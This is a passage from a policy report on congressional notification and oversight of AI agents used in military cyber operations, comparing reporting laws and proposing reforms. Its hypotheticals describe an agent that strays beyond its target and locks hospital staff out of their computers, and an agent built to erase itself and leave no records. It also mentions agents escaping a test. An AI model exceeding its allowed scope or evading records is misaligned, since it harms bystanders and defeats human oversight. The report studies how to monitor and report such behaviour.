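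Records can partly explain what an AI agent did and why. METR's investigators learned a good deal about the Hugging Face attack from what the agents had written, so a command that keeps full records could answer many of the senator's questions. But the investigators needed six days, a lot of computing and free access to the transcripts, while Section 484 gives the committees only a short document and a briefing. If an agent were built to report as little as possible and then erase itself, even the officer would have no records to read.

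Expertise is the hardest test to judge because secrecy keeps outsiders from knowing which members attend, which staff have clearance, or what anyone asks. The members who fought over NSPM-13 clearly understood the subject. Two of the most active, Langevin and Gallagher, have since left Congress, but King remains. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *United States Cyber Command* (2025) lists four senators as present when the cybersecurity subcommittee took testimony from Hartman in April 2025. Four well-informed senators may be enough, and attendance at an open hearing is a poor guide to what happens in closed briefings. Lawmakers' questions to Hartman that spring about hiring and training suggest that they follow readiness, which Congress added to the briefings in 2019.

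The committees cannot stop an operation that ended months ago, but they write the yearly defense law and approve the money. They have amended section 484 three times in eight years, and in 2019 they used the defense act to get a document that the White House had kept from them. Defenders can reasonably call this oversight that worked, though slowly. The main reason for caution is the signing statement, because a President who claims a privilege to withhold reports can make Congress fight for each one.

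Congress has not always used this power to restrain the military. In 2018 the House and Senate negotiators were frustrated that the United States had not responded more aggressively to foreign hackers. King and Gallagher later wrote to Biden to protect the Pentagon's freedom to act. A committee that mainly wants more operations may be satisfied with a briefing that shows the number has risen.

The next test of this power is Cyber Command's much larger budget request for AI in fiscal 2027. Before approving it, an appropriator would want to know how often the command's agents had acted outside their targets and how long it took anyone to notice. The briefers have to update her on the human teams' readiness, but she would have to know enough to ask about the agents.

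## Other notification laws and proposals for changing this one

An appropriator who wants to know what AI agents did could also try to change the law. Congress already requires the executive branch to report several other kinds of secret or dangerous activity. Some of those rules cover problems that section 395 does not address, such as operations that last for months or go wrong.

### Four other reporting rules

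| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipients | Required contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive military operations, 10 U.S.C. 130f | Killing or capturing a specific person, defending US forces or partners, or freeing a captive | 48 hours after the operation | The four defense committees | Not specified |
| Covert action, 50 U.S.C. 3093 | A presidential finding, or a significant change to an approved action | Normally before the action begins | The intelligence committees, or eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances | The finding, including which agencies will take part |
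| War Powers Resolution, section 4 | Sending forces into hostilities, or into a foreign country equipped for combat | 48 hours after the forces go in, then at least every six months | The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate | The reasons, the legal authority, and the expected scope and duration |
| Waivers of Pentagon directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon waives the directive for an autonomous weapon | 30 days after the waiver | The four defense committees | The rationale, a description of the weapon and the expected duration |

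Congress passed section 130f in December 2013 and reused much of its wording in section 395 four years later, including the requirement of 14 days' notice before a change in procedures. According to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations*, section 130f at first required only "prompt" notice, and Congress added the 48-hour deadline in 2016. That deadline suits a raid, because it is clear when the troops have left, but Congress then applied it to cyber operations, which often have no such clear moment.

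The two laws have since diverged on open war. Until 2018, section 130f covered killings and captures by American forces only outside "a declared theater of active armed conflict". Congress replaced that test with an exemption for Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq, then removed the exemption in 2021. Section 395 still exempts acknowledged hostilities. If the military had killed a named Iranian general in March 2026 and cut off his headquarters with a cyberattack the same night, the Secretary would have had to notify the committees of the killing within 48 hours, but not of the cyberattack unless it used an approved cyber weapon.

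The Caracas raid also came under section 130f, because its purpose was to capture a specific person. A notice that described the raid but left out Cyber Command would have satisfied section 130f, though not section 395 if there was a cyber effect.

Section 130f probably does not cover cyber operations, although it includes operations "in self-defense" and a defensive agent that shuts down an attacker's server arguably qualifies. Congress wrote a separate rule for cyber operations, with its own targets and risk tests, and those limits would mean little if section 130f already required notice of the same operations without them.

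The covert action statute is the strictest of the four. The President must normally tell the intelligence committees before the action starts, and must report significant changes in the same way. Agencies must also keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of covert actions, "including significant failures". Section 395 has no equivalent requirement to report failures. If the agent that left its target and locked hospital staff out of their computers had been sent by the CIA under a presidential finding, the CIA would have had to report the incident because it was a significant failure. Under section 395, the Secretary's lawyers would first have to fit the incident into the definition of a sensitive military cyber operation.

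The War Powers Resolution may be too narrow to cover most cyber operations, given how presidents read "hostilities". But its reporting deadline runs from the date forces go in, which the commander always knows, and it requires further reports for as long as they stay.

### Autonomous weapons and cyberspace

Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials normally review such a weapon before formal development and again before anyone uses it in operations. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review if there is an "urgent military need".

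Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, trace how Congress has asked for more information about the directive each year. The fiscal 2024 act required a briefing within 30 days of any change to it. The fiscal 2025 act required annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act added the notices of waivers. These notices must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

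None of this applies to cyber agents as long as the directive excludes them, as its 2023 edition did. Excluded agents need no review and therefore no waiver, so the Pentagon has nothing to report. In June 2026 the President ordered an update to the directive, due by September 3, and it is uncertain whether the exclusion is still in place. The passages of the order that Basumallik and colleagues quote are about keeping up with AI and respecting the chain of command, and they do not mention cyberspace. If the Pentagon did change the directive, it had to brief the defense committees, so members may already know whether the exclusion remains.

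Removing the exclusion would give Congress only limited information about what AI agents do in cyber operations. A waiver notice gives the Pentagon's reason for skipping a review but doesn't cover what the weapon did afterwards. The annual reports cover only lethal weapons, so they would leave out an agent that disables a truck-scheduling server.

### What the fiscal 2026 act requires

The Congressional Research Service's summary of the act's cyber and AI provisions mentions no change to the two 48-hour notices or the quarterly briefings, though the summary is selective. It describes a ban on spending money to modify the authorities of Cyber Command's commander, which should make it harder to move his work to an office that Congress watches less closely.

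Two of the AI provisions could help the committees oversee agents. Section 1533 gives a Pentagon team until June 2027 to write a common framework for assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess the Department's major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year, and that systems still in research or testing do not count. They worry that the most powerful systems may have only a few users. For example, if thirty operators at Army Cyber Command release ECHOTRIBBLE agents, the agents fall below the threshold, however much damage they can do.

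Section 1535 creates a steering committee on advanced AI, which must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Its subjects include oversight of advanced AI and guardrails that leave appropriate decisions to humans. The committee has no dedicated staff or budget, and as of June 30, 2026, nothing public showed whether the Pentagon had set it up by the April deadline. The report would be a good place to explain how the Department counts an agent's operations, and members of Congress could ask for that explanation in advance.

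### The unfinished act for fiscal 2027

The House passed its version in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That month a Senate vote to take up the Armed Services Committee's bill failed, 50 to 46 (LegiScan 2026, *US SB4784*). After the November elections, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, partly because Democrats will take control of both chambers in January. In early December the Pentagon was still seeking Congress's support for a new command for autonomous warfare (Defense Daily, *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*). The provisions described here are therefore proposals that the final act may drop or rewrite.

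According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, its bill would direct the Pentagon to build a department-wide system for using AI agents "at scale and speed" and to write security standards for them. The bill would also write into law a review process for autonomous weapons and "AI capabilities", with rules on human judgment, testing and prohibited uses, and a central repository for incident reports. "AI capabilities" could cover a cyber agent, depending on how the statute defines the term. The summary does not mention giving Congress access to the repository.

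The bill would also let Cyber Command experiment with hiring companies to run limited cyber operations that gain and keep access to systems. The companies would use their own equipment under the commander's authority, while cleared military members or Pentagon civilians watched them directly. These operations would fall outside section 395 because they aim only at access, but the quarterly briefings would probably cover them.

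The House bill focuses on identifying the people responsible. Its text on autonomous weapons, as Basumallik and colleagues quote it, would give the Pentagon a year to write a policy that includes procedures for naming whoever is responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" a use of force. Another section, judging by its heading in Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would test technology for proving that a person authorized a consequential action.

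These measures would help an investigator find the colonel who released an agent, but would not by themselves help determine what the agent did. The Pentagon may also not consider disabling a server a "use of force."

Section 1071 of the Senate committee's bill, listed in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has the same title as section 130f, so it probably amends that law and not section 395. The Senate bill also has a section repealing "existing reporting requirements", and the House bill has one repealing "obsolete" ones, but the headings do not name the reports. Congress could use a single line in such a section to end the quarterly cyber briefings, so a reader checking whether the final act changes the law would need to check these sections as well as the cyber title.

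### An under secretary for cyber

The Senate bill would create an Under Secretary of Defense for Cyber, Information, and Networks. A committee staffer told reporters that this person would be both the Department's chief information officer and the Secretary's principal cyber advisor, according to DefenseScoop's *SASC proposes reorganization of Pentagon's IT, cyber leadership* (2026). The same official would run the Department's networks and advise on operations against other networks.

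Unless Congress also amended section 484, the new under secretary would not be among the three quarterly briefers and would have no duty to brief anyone. The Under Secretary for Policy, who is one of the three, would have to explain operations on which a colleague of equal rank was the Secretary's main advisor. He could not send that colleague's staff, because the law lets each briefer send people only from his own office. In practice the new under secretary would probably attend, though the law would not require it.

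A single senior official might improve the briefings, since he would know about both the defensive and the offensive agents. But he would have a reason to play down the agents' failures if the Secretary had told him to deploy them quickly.

The change could also affect the 48-hour notices. The Secretary must send them however the department is organized, but some office has to write them, and confusion over which one can leave notices unsent. The House committee complained of this problem with special operations troops in 2019. If the Secretary's procedures name the office that now prepares the notices, he would have to change the procedures and warn the committees 14 days in advance.

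### What people have proposed

Ashley Deeks argued in a 2020 law article, *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, that small, hard-to-see operations had already left legislatures trying to hold governments to account after the event, often without much success. She added that autonomy in cyber operations would weaken legislatures further. Her argument is a good reason to judge any change to section 395 by whether it gives Congress information while members can still act on it.

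The published proposals closest to a reform of the notice are Basumallik and colleagues' suggestions for the autonomous weapons directive. They suggest that the Pentagon update the committees when a waiver lasts longer than it had predicted, and regularly if a waiver has no end date. They also suggest that Congress consider putting all or part of the directive into law. If Congress writes detailed rules, they suggest it consider having them expire after one or two years, so that it has to review them again.

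Nobody in that commentary applies these ideas to section 395. The five changes below do so, or borrow from the other reporting laws. They are this report's own analysis, and no named source has proposed them. Two earlier examples help test the changes. The silent agent erases itself on day 30, and its only report arrives on day 33, under a plan that stays open until day 90. The stray agent shuts hospital staff out of their computers and stops on day 3, and an analyst reads its log on day 12.

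| Rule | Silent agent: Congress hears on | Stray agent: Congress hears on |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | Day 92, if the whole plan is one operation | No fixed day, because planners rated every risk low |
| Notice within 48 hours of release | Day 2 | Day 2, but not about the hospitals |
| Notice within 48 hours of discovering unintended harm | No notice, because it caused none | Day 14 |
| Update every 30 days while a plan is open | Days 30, 60 and 90 | Day 30, if the plan is still open |

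#### Notice when a soldier releases an agent

Counting the 48 hours from the agent's release would follow the War Powers Resolution, which also counts from the start. It would avoid arguments about when an operation ends, at least for the first letter, because the command always knows when it released the agent. The letter could state the target, the agent's technical limits, how often it will report and when it must stop. The rule would have to apply to every agent sent to cause an effect abroad, whatever its risk rating, or it would not cover agents that stray.

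The main drawback of notifying Congress during an operation is the risk of a leak. A leaked letter about a finished raid can embarrass the government, but one about an agent still inside a foreign army's network could end the mission. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring that the first letter go only to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. That would be eight people, the same number who are told about the most sensitive covert actions.

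The workload depends on what counts as a release. If the Secretary lets a commander use one kind of agent against one target for six months, a single letter could cover that permission, but the committees would not learn whether the commander had used it once or four hundred times. Requiring a letter for each release would give them that information but would mean far more paperwork. Neither approach slows the operation if the letter is due afterwards.

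#### Notice of unintended harm

This proposal is modeled on the covert action statute's duty to report significant failures. It would close the largest gap in notification when agents stray, because the Secretary would have to notify Congress about the hospitals without deciding whose intent counted or whether anyone could change a risk rating after the event.

If Congress required notice only when an agent went beyond its assigned scope, a commander could avoid the requirement by giving vague orders. A better trigger is harm to someone the command did not mean to affect, because it does not depend on how the order was worded.

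If the notice period starts at discovery, a command can also gain time by not reading the agent's log, so the rule needs a deadline for reading it. If someone had to read the log within three days of the agent stopping, the notice about the hospitals would be due by day 8 instead of day 14. This deadline would not help if an agent stopped without notifying anyone. For that case, the command would have to state in advance when it would check by other means.

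This change would reveal little that is still secret, since the agent has usually finished and the victim already knows that something happened. It would add work, because someone would have to read the logs, including the many that show nothing wrong, and decide how much harm warrants a letter. The Senate bill's incident repository might serve part of the same purpose if commands had to enter cyber agents' mistakes in it and committee staff could read it.

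#### Updates on long operations

Regular updates would apply the suggestion about open-ended waivers to open-ended plans. A commander could no longer postpone the first report indefinitely by extending his plan. In the case of the silent agent, the command could report on day 30 only that it had released an agent and heard nothing from it. Even that would tell members that an American program was inside a foreign army's network and that its commander did not know what it was doing, and some of them would have questions. The letter on day 60 could describe all three outages.

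Updates would do less about the stray agent, because none would be due if the command closed the operation on day 3. They would also quickly become routine. A command with fifty open plans would have to send fifty updates every 30 days, or about 600 a year, and most would show no change. Combining them into one monthly letter would reduce the paperwork but make it easier to miss a paragraph reporting a problem.

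#### Logs that the command has to keep

The table omits logs because Congress learns nothing from a log until someone reads it, but the duty to report harm depends on them. It is easy to keep a full record of what an agent does when it runs on American computers, and the AI companies' investigations in 2026 show how much people can learn from such records months later.

Agents built to leave no trace cannot safely keep a record of their actions or send one back. For these agents, Congress could instead require the command to keep what it already holds: an exact copy of the agent and its AI model, its instructions and limits, the approvals, and any report it sent. Investigators could then run the copy on a test network to see how it tends to behave on a network like the target's, but they still could not know what it did during the operation.

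#### An outside audit

No one independently checks the quarterly briefings. An inspector general with cleared staff could do so by comparing a sample of operations with what the committees heard. The Senate bill would require an independent review of Cyber Command, but the review would cover its organization and resources.

Cyber Command reported more than 8,000 missions for 2025, so it matters how auditors choose which ones to examine. If they picked one in a hundred at random, they would have about 80 cases a year, and a single stray agent would have only a 1% chance of being among them. They would do better to examine every operation in which an agent caused an effect and only a few of the others. An auditor could then ask why the silent agent's plan stayed open for two months after the agent had gone. In the case of the stray agent, the auditor would find the hospitals in the log even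 if no one had thought them worth reporting.

An audit comes months too late to help in a crisis. It also lets more people know about sensitive operations, and the work is slow, as METR's six days with the Hugging Face transcripts showed. But it is the only one of the five that could catch a mistake the command had not recognized.

### Speed and secrecy

The Pentagon would probably object that most of this would slow it down. In his AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, Secretary Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI's behavior does not fully match what its users want. Rudd and Eubank have also stressed speed.

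Speed is a weak objection to a letter sent after the fact, because none of the notices above would make a commander wait before releasing an agent. The memo's case for speed is about building and fielding AI, not about what the Department tells Congress afterwards. If, as Eubank says, an agent can do six months of analysis in two days, the command should also have time to describe the result.

The objection is stronger against requiring logs and checks. An operator who has to read one agent's log before turning to the next cannot run fifty at once, and a limit on how long an agent may stay silent rules out some missions. Congress might still reasonably want to impose these restrictions, because a command has to be able to check its agents in order to report on them.

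The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to these changes than the need for speed. The White House didn't tell Congress about the Caracas raid beforehand, partly because it feared leaks, and each of these changes would require more written detail. Some of the letters might also describe methods that work only while the target doesn't know about them. The covert action statute offers a partial answer, because presidents have long told congressional leaders about such actions before they begin. But that statute covers a modest number of presidential decisions, while a rule requiring a notice for each agent might cover hundreds of decisions made by a colonel.

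### The case for leaving the text alone

A defender of the present text could say that Congress has already given the Secretary and the committees the powers they need. The Secretary's procedures could count each release of an agent as an operation, require a daily report where possible, and name an officer who must review the risk ratings afterwards. Members can ask about agents at the quarterly briefings, and the committees can respond to poor answers through the budget, which they write.

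Another argument against adding detail to the statute is that AI agents change every few months, while Congress amends section 395 every few years at best. A rule written for the agents of 2026 could fit those of 2029 badly. Basumallik and colleagues make a similar point about AI standards, which is why they suggest expiry dates. Section 395 has lasted partly because it does not mention any technology.

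This argument is persuasive for most of the definition, because the Secretary can decide how to count operations faster than Congress can, and he can change his answer when the agents change. It is much weaker on unintended harm. His power to call a low-risk matter "appropriate" for notice does not cover an agent that escaped from a test, or one that broke something when its orders were only to copy files. He could still tell the committees voluntarily, but members would then be relying on his goodwill when the news was embarrassing.

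The defender's case also depends on procedures that outsiders cannot read. If those procedures already contain a sensible rule for agents, a new statute would add little. The committees have the procedures and can check, so the simplest first step would need no legislation. A committee could ask the Secretary in writing when, under his procedures, an operation by an agent that sends no reports is over.
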